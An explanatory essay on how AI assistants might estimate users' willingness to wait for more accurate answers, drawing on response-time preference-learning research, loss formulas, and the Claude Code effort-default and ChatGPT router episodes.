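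Suppose the slow answer took 60 seconds longer and is 10 percentage points more likely to be right. A user who would wait only 100 seconds to get a right answer instead of a wrong one should still prefer the slow answer once it is on the screen. If the assistant put the 60-second delay into the logistic formula, it would infer that the user would wait more than 600 seconds. After many such comparisons, its estimate of c would approach zero, as if the user had unlimited patience. How an answer appears can also affect these votes, as the replayed answers on compar:IA showed.

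The assistant can avoid this problem by asking before the wait begins. It could also show the quick answer immediately and let the user decide whether to wait for a checked one. The user can then judge from the quick answer how much a check is likely to help. If they decline, it may be because the answer already looks right, so the assistant shouldn't assume they expected an average gain.

### What response times add to a choice

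A user's decision time is also informative, because people tend to decide faster when their preference is strong. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses this to learn preferences from fewer choices. Like the economists' method described earlier, its method divides a person's average choice by their average decision time, which gives 2v/a.

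Response times help most when preferences are strong. With a threshold of 2, a person with a drift rate of 2 picks their preferred option 98% of the time, and one with a drift rate of 4 picks theirs 99.97% of the time. After ten choices, both have probably picked their preferred option every time, so the choices don't show whose preference is stronger. But their average decision times are 0.48 and 0.25 seconds, and ten decisions are usually enough to reveal the difference. For weak preferences, response times added little but did no harm.

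Li, Zhang and colleagues tested the method on three datasets of real choices and response times. They fitted a diffusion model to each participant, simulated new choices from it, and measured how often an algorithm found the participant's favorite option within a fixed total time. Using response times reduced the errors in all three datasets, and not knowing the non-decision time made little difference.

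This method needs the average decision time for each pair of options, but most people see a pair only once. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a model to predict the average time instead. To limit the effect of wrong predictions, they first make a rough estimate of how strong each preference is, then adjust each choice according to how far the actual time was from the prediction.

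Suppose the true strength is 2, the rough estimate is 1.9 and the predicted time is 0.1 seconds too long. Without the adjustment, the error in the time changes the quantity the method fits by 0.1 × 2, or 0.2. With the adjustment, the change is the error in the time multiplied by the error in the rough estimate, or 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Because the product of two small errors is very small, the predictions only have to be roughly right.

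### Why a cautious user can look indifferent

Slow choices can also come from a high threshold, so a method that assumes everyone has the same threshold will underestimate how strongly cautious people feel. Dana and Eli have equally strong preferences, but Eli is more cautious:

| | Threshold | Drift rate | Chooses the preferred option | Mean decision time | Drift rate inferred if everyone's threshold is 1.4 |
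|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 1.4 | 1.0 | 80% | 0.42 s | 1.0 |
| Eli | 2.8 | 1.0 | 94% | 1.24 s | 0.5 |

Eli picks his preferred option more reliably than Dana, yet the method makes his preference look half as strong.

Li, Zhang and colleagues treat the threshold as unknown and estimate each preference divided by the threshold. This is enough to rank options for one person, because that person's threshold is the same for every option. It is also enough to estimate w/c, because the threshold cancels out of the ratio. But if an assistant pooled Dana's and Eli's choices to estimate a single w and c, Eli's preferences would have less influence on the estimates than Dana's.

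Sawarni and colleagues set the threshold to 1 in their main analysis and give a version for an unknown threshold in an appendix. They simulated all the response times and assumed that everyone has the same preferences. In their test with an unknown threshold, raising it fivefold increased the average squared error from 13.1 to 20.2 when they used choices alone, but only from 9.3 to 10.1 with their method. Estimates from choices alone are worse for cautious people because they choose so consistently. The test raised the threshold for everyone at once, so it doesn't show what happens when cautious and hasty people are mixed.

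*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by comparing each person's response times only with their own. If Dana made one choice in 0.3 seconds and another in 0.6, and Eli took 0.9 and 1.8 seconds over the same choices, the method treats the first preference as stronger for both of them. It uses only the order of the times, so a few very long ones have little effect. It can also group choices by session, in case someone is hasty one day and careful the next.

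With simulated times, ResponseRank needed 61% to 83% as much data as a method that used choices alone. But when Kaufmann and colleagues tried it on real response times from 227 paid workers who compared AI answers, the times didn't help. The workers had also rated how strong their preferences were and written justifications, and the recorded times probably included these steps. An assistant's logs would have the same weakness. Times for a simple choice between "quick" and "checked" buttons would include less besides the choice itself.

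In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) trained a language model to predict a new person's next choice from a few earlier choices and response times, without further training. They give everyone the same threshold and suggest that any differences can be absorbed into the strength of the preferences. That works for choices but not for response times. To match Eli's choices with a threshold of 1.4, we would need a drift rate of 2, which implies a decision time of 0.31 seconds, when he actually takes four times as long.

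Even so, response times helped the model predict real food choices by 42 people. When the model had 16 example choices from people it hadn't been trained on, adding response times raised its accuracy from 63% to 71%. With four examples, accuracy rose from 58% to 61%. Accuracy depends only on which option the model predicts, so this test wouldn't show whether it underestimated the preferences of cautious people. Sun and colleagues also treated several new people as one group with shared preferences, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work for a single user.

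### Asking the user

An assistant could ask users what they want, for example through an effort setting. Zeng and colleagues argue that people often don't know what an abstract parameter does. They didn't test this, but it is plausible for effort levels because waiting times vary within a level.

What we can infer from a setting depends on what the user thinks it does. If a user picks the medium answer from the first table and knows how long each answer takes and how accurate it is, the most they would wait to avoid one wrong answer is between 170 and 2,000 seconds. If they think the slow answer takes ten minutes instead of two, their choice shows only that this maximum is below 11,600 seconds. We can infer even less from a setting the user has never touched. Labels such as "about 20 seconds, right 9 times in 10" would make the setting easier to use and the choice easier to interpret.

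Asking people how strongly they feel isn't always informative either. In Kaufmann and colleagues' study, workers labeled each preference as slight or clear. Adding these labels improved the model's score on a separate benchmark by only 0.6 percentage points, which could have been chance. Agreement between workers was a better measure of strength, improving the score by 3 points. But agreement between workers won't help an assistant with a single user, whose preferences may be unlike anyone else's.

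Asking also takes the user's time. Suppose a new user comes from the population in the table of four prices, and the assistant can give the quick, medium or slow answer. With no other information about the user, it should give the medium one. Users with a price of 100 seconds then lose the equivalent of 7 seconds per request, those with a price of 2,700 seconds lose the equivalent of 35, and the others lose nothing. The average loss is 5.6 seconds per request, which is the most that asking about the price could save on average. If a question revealed the price perfectly and took 10 seconds to read and answer, the average saving would exceed that time by the second request, as long as the user's price stayed the same.

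After the user has made the two choices described earlier, the average loss falls to 1.4 seconds. It would then take seven requests to recover the time spent on another 10-second question, and by then the user's situation may have changed.

On long tasks, however, a 10-second question can be worth asking even if the answer applies only to that request. Suppose the assistant can answer in 30 seconds and be right 60% of the time, or work for ten minutes and be right 90% of the time. Only users who would give up more than 1,900 seconds to avoid an error should want the longer version. If the assistant always gives the quick answer, the 10% of users who would give up 2,700 seconds lose the equivalent of 240 seconds each. That averages 24 seconds across all users, which is more than the 10 seconds the question takes.

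People also differ in how willing they are to be interrupted. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (Xuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied assistants that offer help without being asked. The researchers trained a model on simulated conversations with 1,000 invented people, whose preferences included when to interrupt and when to ask permission. They then adapted the model to each real user from simple feedback. In a study with 34 people, participants preferred the personalized assistant's responses more often, and their trust and satisfaction grew over several sessions. An assistant could learn in a similar way whether a user minds being asked about waiting, though the study wasn't about speed and accuracy.

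Users can also state their preference between speed and accuracy when it matters. A stated deadline should override what the assistant has inferred from past behavior. An "Answer now" button, shown while the assistant is working, would let users signal impatience without interrupting them. Each press would end the wait and record how long the user had been willing to wait.

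## What a wrong estimate costs

Even an assistant that offers choices and lets users end a wait early will misjudge some people. How much a mistake harms the user depends mostly on how quickly more thinking improves the answer.

### A formula for the loss

Suppose that after t seconds of thinking, the chance of a correct answer is

q∞ − D × exp(−t/T)

Here q∞ is the accuracy the assistant would reach with unlimited time, and D is how much lower its accuracy would be if it answered at once. T is the number of seconds of thinking needed to shrink that gap to 37% of its original size. After 2T seconds, 14% remains.

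The user should wait as long as another second prevents enough errors to be worth it. The best thinking time is therefore

T × ln(wD / (cT))

or zero if this is negative. If the assistant's estimate of w/c is k times the true value, it thinks for T × ln k seconds too long, or stops too early if k is below 1. The user's score, U, falls by

cT × (ln k + 1/k − 1)

Dividing by c gives the loss in seconds of waiting. The table shows examples for a user who would wait up to 400 seconds to avoid an error, with D = 0.2 and T = 10 seconds.

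| Estimated price of an error | Thinking time | Chance of an error that more thinking would prevent | Loss per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 s | 6.9 s | 10% | 16.1 s |
| 200 s | 13.9 s | 5% | 3.1 s |
| 400 s (correct) | 20.8 s | 2.5% | 0 |
| 800 s | 27.7 s | 1.25% | 1.9 s |
| 1,600 s | 34.7 s | 0.6% | 6.4 s |

Small mistakes do little harm. If the estimate is 20% too high, the user loses less than a fifth of a second. Large underestimates do more harm than large overestimates because the first seconds of thinking prevent the most errors. A fourfold underestimate shortens the wait by 13.9 seconds but adds 7.5 percentage points to the error rate, while a fourfold overestimate lengthens the wait by the same amount and removes only 1.9 points.

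For a given k, the loss in seconds depends only on T, as long as some thinking is worthwhile. On a long task where T is ten minutes, a fourfold underestimate loses the equivalent of 16 minutes. A fourfold mistake about D has the same effect as one about the user, so an assistant with a good estimate of its user's preferences still needs a good estimate of how much the question would benefit from thinking.

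If the assistant is unsure about the user's preferences, it should lean toward thinking longer. Suppose one error is as bad for the user as waiting either 100 or 1,600 seconds, with equal probability. Compared with knowing the true value, the assistant loses the equivalent of 11.3 seconds on average if it acts on the geometric mean of 400, but only 7.5 if it acts on the arithmetic mean of 850.

That advice depends on the shape of the curve. If more thinking could prevent at most one error per hundred answers, the user in the table should get an answer at once. An underestimate would not change that, but a fourfold overestimate would make them wait 4.7 seconds, for a net loss equivalent to 3.2 seconds. The loss would be larger if thinking too long made answers less accurate.

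A deadline can also reverse the asymmetry. Suppose accuracy with unlimited time is 95%, and an airline desk clerk will turn to the next customer after 25 seconds. With a fourfold underestimate, the user still loses 16 seconds, but with a fourfold overestimate, they get no answer. If that is as bad as a wrong answer, they lose the equivalent of 374 seconds.

### One default for many users

Companies mostly act on estimates about groups, by choosing a default for everyone who doesn't change it. Here are the losses from two possible defaults for the four kinds of user in the previous section, with the same accuracy curve:

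| Price of an error | Share of users | Loss if the assistant thinks for 17.9 s | Loss if it thinks for 24.8 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 s | 30% | 4.3 s | 9.6 s |
| 300 s | 40% | 0 | 1.9 s |
| 900 s | 20% | 9.0 s | 0.9 s |
| 2,700 s | 10% | 58.0 s | 20.0 s |
| Average | | 8.9 s | 5.8 s |

Most of these users (70%) would choose the shorter time, but it is the worse default on average because the most careful tenth would lose almost a minute per request. To choose a good default, a company needs to know both how many users prefer each option and how much each group would lose.

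The table also shows how accurate individual estimates must be to beat the best default. If they were always wrong by a factor of two, too high as often as too low, users would lose 2.5 seconds per request, which is less than with the default. If they were wrong by a factor of four, users would lose over 9 seconds, which is more than with the default. The break-even point is a factor of about three.

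### Claude Code's default effort

Anthropic faced this kind of choice with Claude Code, its coding agent. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company released the model Opus 4.6 in February 2026 with high effort as the default. Some users complained that it occasionally thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort was slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks. It also avoided very long waits and used less of people's usage allowances. Anthropic made medium effort the default on March 4 and explained the change in a message inside the product.

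Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added notices at startup and a visible effort selector, but most users kept the medium setting. On April 7 it reversed the change, which it now calls "the wrong tradeoff".

Most users kept medium effort, but this is weak evidence that they preferred it. Suppose half of them preferred medium and half preferred high. If 98% of the first group and 70% of the second left the setting alone, 84% of users would keep the default. Keeping it would raise the chance that a given user preferred medium from 50% to only 58%. Switching to high would be much stronger evidence, raising the chance that the user preferred high from 50% to 94%.

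Complaints are also hard to interpret because people who liked the faster responses had no reason to write in. Users complained about waiting when the default was high effort and about quality when it was medium. These complaints show that each default hurt some users, but not how many or how badly.

Users told Anthropic that they would rather start with more intelligence and choose lower effort for simple tasks. This makes sense because users can see a long wait and know which setting will shorten it, but they may not realize that more effort would have improved a poor answer.

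From March 26, a bug also caused Claude Code to repeatedly discard the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, which made the model forgetful and repetitive. Complaints in the last 12 days before the reversal could have come from the bug, the lower effort or both. Anthropic says it struggled at first to distinguish the reports from normal variation in feedback, and its own tests did not initially reproduce the problems.

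An assistant studying one user would face the same difficulties and have far less data. If a programmer starts repeating requests, she may want more careful answers, or she may have run into a bug.

### ChatGPT's router

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it tried to choose the amount of reasoning for each request with a router, which sent most questions to a fast model and harder ones to a reasoning model. The GPT-5 system card lists three signals OpenAI used to keep training the router: when users switched models, how often they preferred a response, and whether answers were measurably correct.

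The router made reasoning much more common. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the use of reasoning models rose from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. But the router was unpredictable, and an entrepreneur told Fortune (2025), "When routing hits, it feels like magic. When it whiffs, it feels broken." OpenAI responded by fixing routing bugs, raising usage limits and bringing back an older model for some paying users.

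On December 11, 2025, OpenAI stopped automatic model switching for Free users and subscribers to Go, its cheapest paid plan, who then got the fast model unless they selected reasoning. OpenAI told WIRED that feedback showed these users preferred the standard chat experience. According to The Decoder's summary of WIRED's report, a source familiar with the matter said automatic switching had reduced the number of daily users because reasoning could take minutes. Reasoning is also expensive, and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* presents the change as a way to save money, which could be true alongside the other two explanations.

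None of the router's signals clearly measures how long a user is willing to wait. Correctness and preferences between two finished answers don't account for time. Switching models can reflect impatience, but people also switch to save their allowance or because they like another model's tone. The Decoder reports that paying customers' allowance for reasoning requests fell sharply at launch, before OpenAI raised it. During that period, someone who stopped choosing the reasoning model might have been saving their allowance rather than avoiding the wait.

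The rise from under 1% to 7% is no better as evidence of preference, because the router made most of the new choices. The low figure before the launch is ambiguous too. Many free users probably didn't want to wait, but many may not have known that a reasoning model existed.

The number of daily users partly reflects waiting times, but it combines everyone's reactions to everything that changed, so a fall could come from long waits, routing errors or the loss of a favorite model. It also measures only whether people came back, and someone who got a thorough answer on Monday may not have needed to return on Tuesday.

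OpenAI has since moved further away from choosing for individual users. On September 14, 2026, it ended automatic switching for Plus and Pro users as well, according to *OpenAI's ChatGPT release notes*. In December 2026, it still offered Business customers a setting for automatic extra thinking. Most other people choose for themselves, though OpenAI can still switch models automatically for safety.

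OpenAI still adjusts how long its models think at each setting. In January 2026 it shortened two thinking levels after observing that users preferred faster responses, according to its *Model Release Notes*. It accidentally shortened the Extended level too and didn't restore it until February 4. For over three weeks, people who had asked for more thinking got less of it. An assistant that recorded their behavior in that period would have learned how they reacted to a setting that no longer matched its label.

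### Why some mistakes last

Users can show that an assistant is too slow by leaving or pressing "Answer now", a button that ChatGPT already had when OpenAI withdrew the router. They have no similar way to show that it is too fast, because there is no wait to cut short. After a hundred answers that each took 6.9 seconds, the assistant's log shows that the user will wait at least 6.9 seconds, but not whether they would have waited 20 or 200.

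The more serious mistake in the first table is therefore also the one that behavior during waits is least likely to correct, and an assistant can even make it worse. Suppose a user leaves after half of the wrong answers they get. Over a hundred requests, they will leave ten times if the assistant gives quick answers that are right 80% of the time, but five times if it gives slower answers that are right 90% of the time. An assistant that treated every departure as impatience would respond to its own errors by answering faster, and so make more errors.

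Users also adapt. Someone who keeps getting shallow answers to legal questions may take those questions elsewhere and use the assistant only to convert units and check spellings. Quick answers are right for the remaining requests, so the assistant's estimate will seem increasingly accurate, but only because the assistant no longer receives the requests it handled badly.

The same problem affects a router that learns from millions of people. If it almost never gives one group slow answers, it collects almost no evidence about whether that group would value them, no matter how much other data it has.

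### People an assistant is likely to misread

Random mistakes partly cancel out over many requests, but mistakes caused by a lasting trait of the user don't, and they affect the same people every time.

An assistant that mistakes an expert's speed for haste can wrongly conclude that the expert cares less about errors than a slower person does. In the drift-diffusion model, an expert with a threshold of 1.4 and a drift rate of 3 decides in 0.23 seconds on average and is right 98.5% of the time. Someone with the same threshold and a drift rate of 1 takes 0.42 seconds and is right 80% of the time. If both have chosen their thresholds well, the expert considers an error as bad as a 4.2-second delay, compared with 3.3 seconds for the slower person. Even an assistant that inferred this correctly would have to find out what the expert wants from a machine. A tax lawyer may be happy with a quick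 draft because she'll spot any mistakes, or she may only ask about problems that are hard enough to need a long answer.

For older people, the likely mistake is in the other direction. Starns and Ratcliff found that older adults stayed further from the best threshold than younger adults did. Since most people start out too cautious, an assistant that treated older users' thresholds as deliberate would probably overestimate how much they wanted to avoid errors. Mistaking slow button presses for deliberation would increase the overestimate. An older user might then face long waits because they are slow to press buttons on a touchscreen.

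Differences in typing speed cause larger errors. A 60-word message takes three minutes to type at 20 words a minute and one minute at 60. An assistant that used the gap between messages as a measure of care would mistake the slower typist's two extra minutes for thought. It could also misjudge people writing in a second language or using assistive technology. Comparing each user only with their own past behavior, as ResponseRank does, would help.

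A preference inferred on one occasion may not hold on another. The traveler at the airline desk would wait up to 100 seconds to avoid an error, so the assistant rightly gives them the 3-second answer from the report's first table. At home, the same person would wait up to an hour. If the assistant has stored the preference from the desk as a personal trait and still gives the fast answer, they lose the equivalent of 423 seconds on each request. They would have lost the equivalent of 102 seconds if it had given them the slow answer at the desk.

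### Impulses and considered preferences

An accurate prediction of what a user will do can still be a poor guide to what they want. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) argues that many algorithms predict behavior when their purpose is to serve a mental state behind it. For example, a recommender system predicts clicks but is supposed to identify preferences, and an algorithm predicts a radiologist's in-the-moment diagnosis, although the goal is to capture the radiologist's reflective judgment. People click mindlessly, and the paper points out that tired experts make systematic errors, so an algorithm that predicts behavior more accurately also reproduces these faults more faithfully.

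*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) models how this happens on social media. Each item has one value to a fast, impulsive system in the user's mind and another to a slower, more considered one. If an item appeals to the impulsive system, the user moves on to the next item, whether or not they would choose to stay on reflection. A change that increases use can therefore leave people better or worse off, and it is hard to tell which, even from detailed experiments on their behavior.

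Waiting for an assistant can create a similar conflict. Suppose a user would, on reflection, wait up to 400 seconds to avoid an error, but gets restless and presses "Answer now" after 8 seconds. With the accuracy curve above, each press is as bad for them as 13 seconds of extra waiting. An assistant that treated 8 seconds as their ideal wait would infer a limit of 111 seconds instead of 400. If it then always stopped at 8 seconds, the user would never again have the chance to wait longer.

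For the same reason, the fall in ChatGPT's daily users is hard to interpret. People may have left because the waits weren't worth it to them, or because they acted on momentary impatience despite preferring better answers, and we can't tell which from the number of users.

An assistant shouldn't assume that users, on reflection, prefer slow answers, since that would give it an excuse to ignore anyone who complained. Choices people make when they aren't waiting, such as a setting they pick in advance, are better evidence. The assistant could also occasionally ask users who skipped ahead and then saw the full answer whether they would rather have waited. If someone regularly skips ahead and regularly says they don't regret it, the assistant should accept that they prefer the faster answer.

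### When worse service pays the provider

Mahmood's game, described earlier from the user's side, shows that a provider can gain from serving the user badly. In the cases so far, the assistant was trying to serve the user and sometimes failed. In the game, the provider pays for computation each time a model runs and loses some expected future revenue whenever a user abandons a task. It chooses which model to run and how likely it is to switch to the stronger one after a failure. The user then decides whether to keep trying.

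Suppose a standard model takes 10 seconds, works 40% of the time and costs 1 cent to run. A reasoning model takes 16 seconds, works 80% of the time and costs 4 cents. If both are worth the wait, users keep going until they succeed:

| Model | Average wait per success | Average cost to the provider per success |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25 s | 2.5 cents |
| Reasoning | 20 s | 5 cents |

The user is better off with the reasoning model, and the provider is better off with the standard one. They want the same model only if one model has both the shorter wait and the lower cost per success.

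The conflict is worse when only the stronger model is worth waiting for. In the earlier example, success was worth 40 seconds to the user, the fast model took 10 seconds and worked 20% of the time, and the strong one took 16 seconds and worked 50% of the time. Using the strong model from the start would leave the user 8 seconds better off on average than not asking. Suppose the fast model costs 1 cent per attempt and the strong one costs 5 cents. If an abandoned task costs the provider less than 7.8 cents in future revenue, its cheapest policy is to offer only the fast model and let the user leave when it fails. Above that amount, the cheapest policy is to switch to the strong model after one in five failures, which is just enough to keep the user trying. Either policy leaves the user 2 seconds worse off on average than not asking.

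A provider can even gain by slowing its models. For the models in the table, suppose that success is worth 60 seconds to the user and an abandoned task costs the provider only 1 cent. At normal speed, the provider pays 2.5 cents per task. If it slows both models until neither is worth waiting for, users give up after one failed attempt and the provider's average cost falls to 1.6 cents. Mahmood calls this a hidden price increase, because the subscription costs the same but buys less. The provider gains only if losing a task costs it less than completing one.

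This is a theoretical result, and the paper gives no evidence that any company does it. The result assumes that users know the provider's policy and always notice when an answer has failed. If users can't tell that a quick answer is wrong, they won't ask again or leave, and the cheap model becomes even more attractive to the provider.

The incentives also depend on how a provider earns money. In February 2026, OpenAI began testing ads for Free and Go users in the United States. If visits bring in revenue, losing a user costs more, which makes deliberate slowness less attractive. But a provider that shows ads could also earn more from answers that need several follow-ups.

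These incentives make it harder to trust the claim that users prefer faster answers. The claim may well be true, but a company that saves money by believing it has less reason to look for contrary evidence. Outsiders could judge it better if companies published how they measured the preference and whether users had also tried slower answers.

### Limiting the damage

Occasional exploration corrects mistaken estimates that would otherwise last. Suppose an assistant estimates that a user considers an error as bad as 400 seconds of waiting, and it tests this by thinking for 34.7 seconds instead of 20.8 on one request in fifty. If the estimate is right, the test leaves the user worse off by the equivalent of 0.13 seconds per request on average. If there is a 10% chance that the true figure is 1,600 seconds, never correcting the estimate has an expected loss of 1.6 seconds per request, so the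 test is worthwhile even if it takes many requests to give a clear result. The assistant should skip the test when the user has mentioned a deadline. It would be better still to show the quick answer first and offer to keep checking.

*A minimum level of accuracy* protects users when an error would be serious. Suppose a user asks about the dose of a medicine and would wait up to ten hours, or 36,000 seconds, to avoid an error. If the assistant uses its usual estimate of 400 seconds, the loss is equivalent to 845 seconds. Thinking for at least 45 seconds about any medical question would reduce the loss to 49 seconds. This rule would add a loss of about 15 seconds whenever the question was ordinary, so it is worth having if at least one medical question in fifty is this serious. The rule works only if extra thinking improves the answers. The assistant should also make an exception for emergencies,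 such as a child having just swallowed a pill, and give immediate instructions before the checked answer.

The router had one such protection, which sent conversations with signs of psychological distress to models designed to handle them. According to The Decoder, free users lost this protection when OpenAI withdrew the router. OpenAI replied that the new default model did better on safety tests than its predecessor. Before removing a personal or automatic system, a company should check what else the system does.

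Letting estimates expire limits the harm from one unusual day. Suppose the assistant has estimated a user's price at 100 seconds, when both the true figure and the average for all users are 400. If the assistant halves the gap between its estimate and the average on a log scale every month without new evidence, the estimate rises to 200 after one month and 283 after two. The loss per request falls from 16.1 seconds to 3.1 and then 0.7. If the user's price really is 100, the user instead loses 1.9 seconds per request after one month and 3.9 after two as the estimate moves toward the average, so the assistant should renew the estimate whenever it gets new evidence. Signs of a temporary hurry should expire within hours. The assistant should also discard what it has learned about a particular effort level when the model changes.

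*Visible, reversible settings* let users correct mistakes themselves. An assistant could show "Quick answer, because you often skip the wait" next to a button for a longer answer. Such settings probably won't be enough without a good default, since most Claude Code users kept the default even after Anthropic made the setting more prominent. Mahmood also recommends service guarantees and the freedom to choose a model or cancel, because these make it harder for a provider to profit from poor service.

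A good setting also produces better evidence. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the same model now powers both quick and slow responses for Plus and Pro users, so that higher effort feels like extra time rather than a different personality. Users are therefore less likely to change the effort level because of tone. Paying users of ChatGPT's mobile apps can hold down the send button to pick a model for one message without changing their default. An assistant could treat a one-message choice as evidence about the situation and a change to the default as evidence about the person.

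Companies can protect users from wrong estimates of a group's preferences by introducing changes gradually. Anthropic has promised longer trial periods, broader tests and gradual rollouts for any change that might make its models less capable. If it gave a new default to a random half of users first, it could compare the two halves while both were exposed to the same bugs. It would still have to measure more than usage, such as whether users' code worked a week later.
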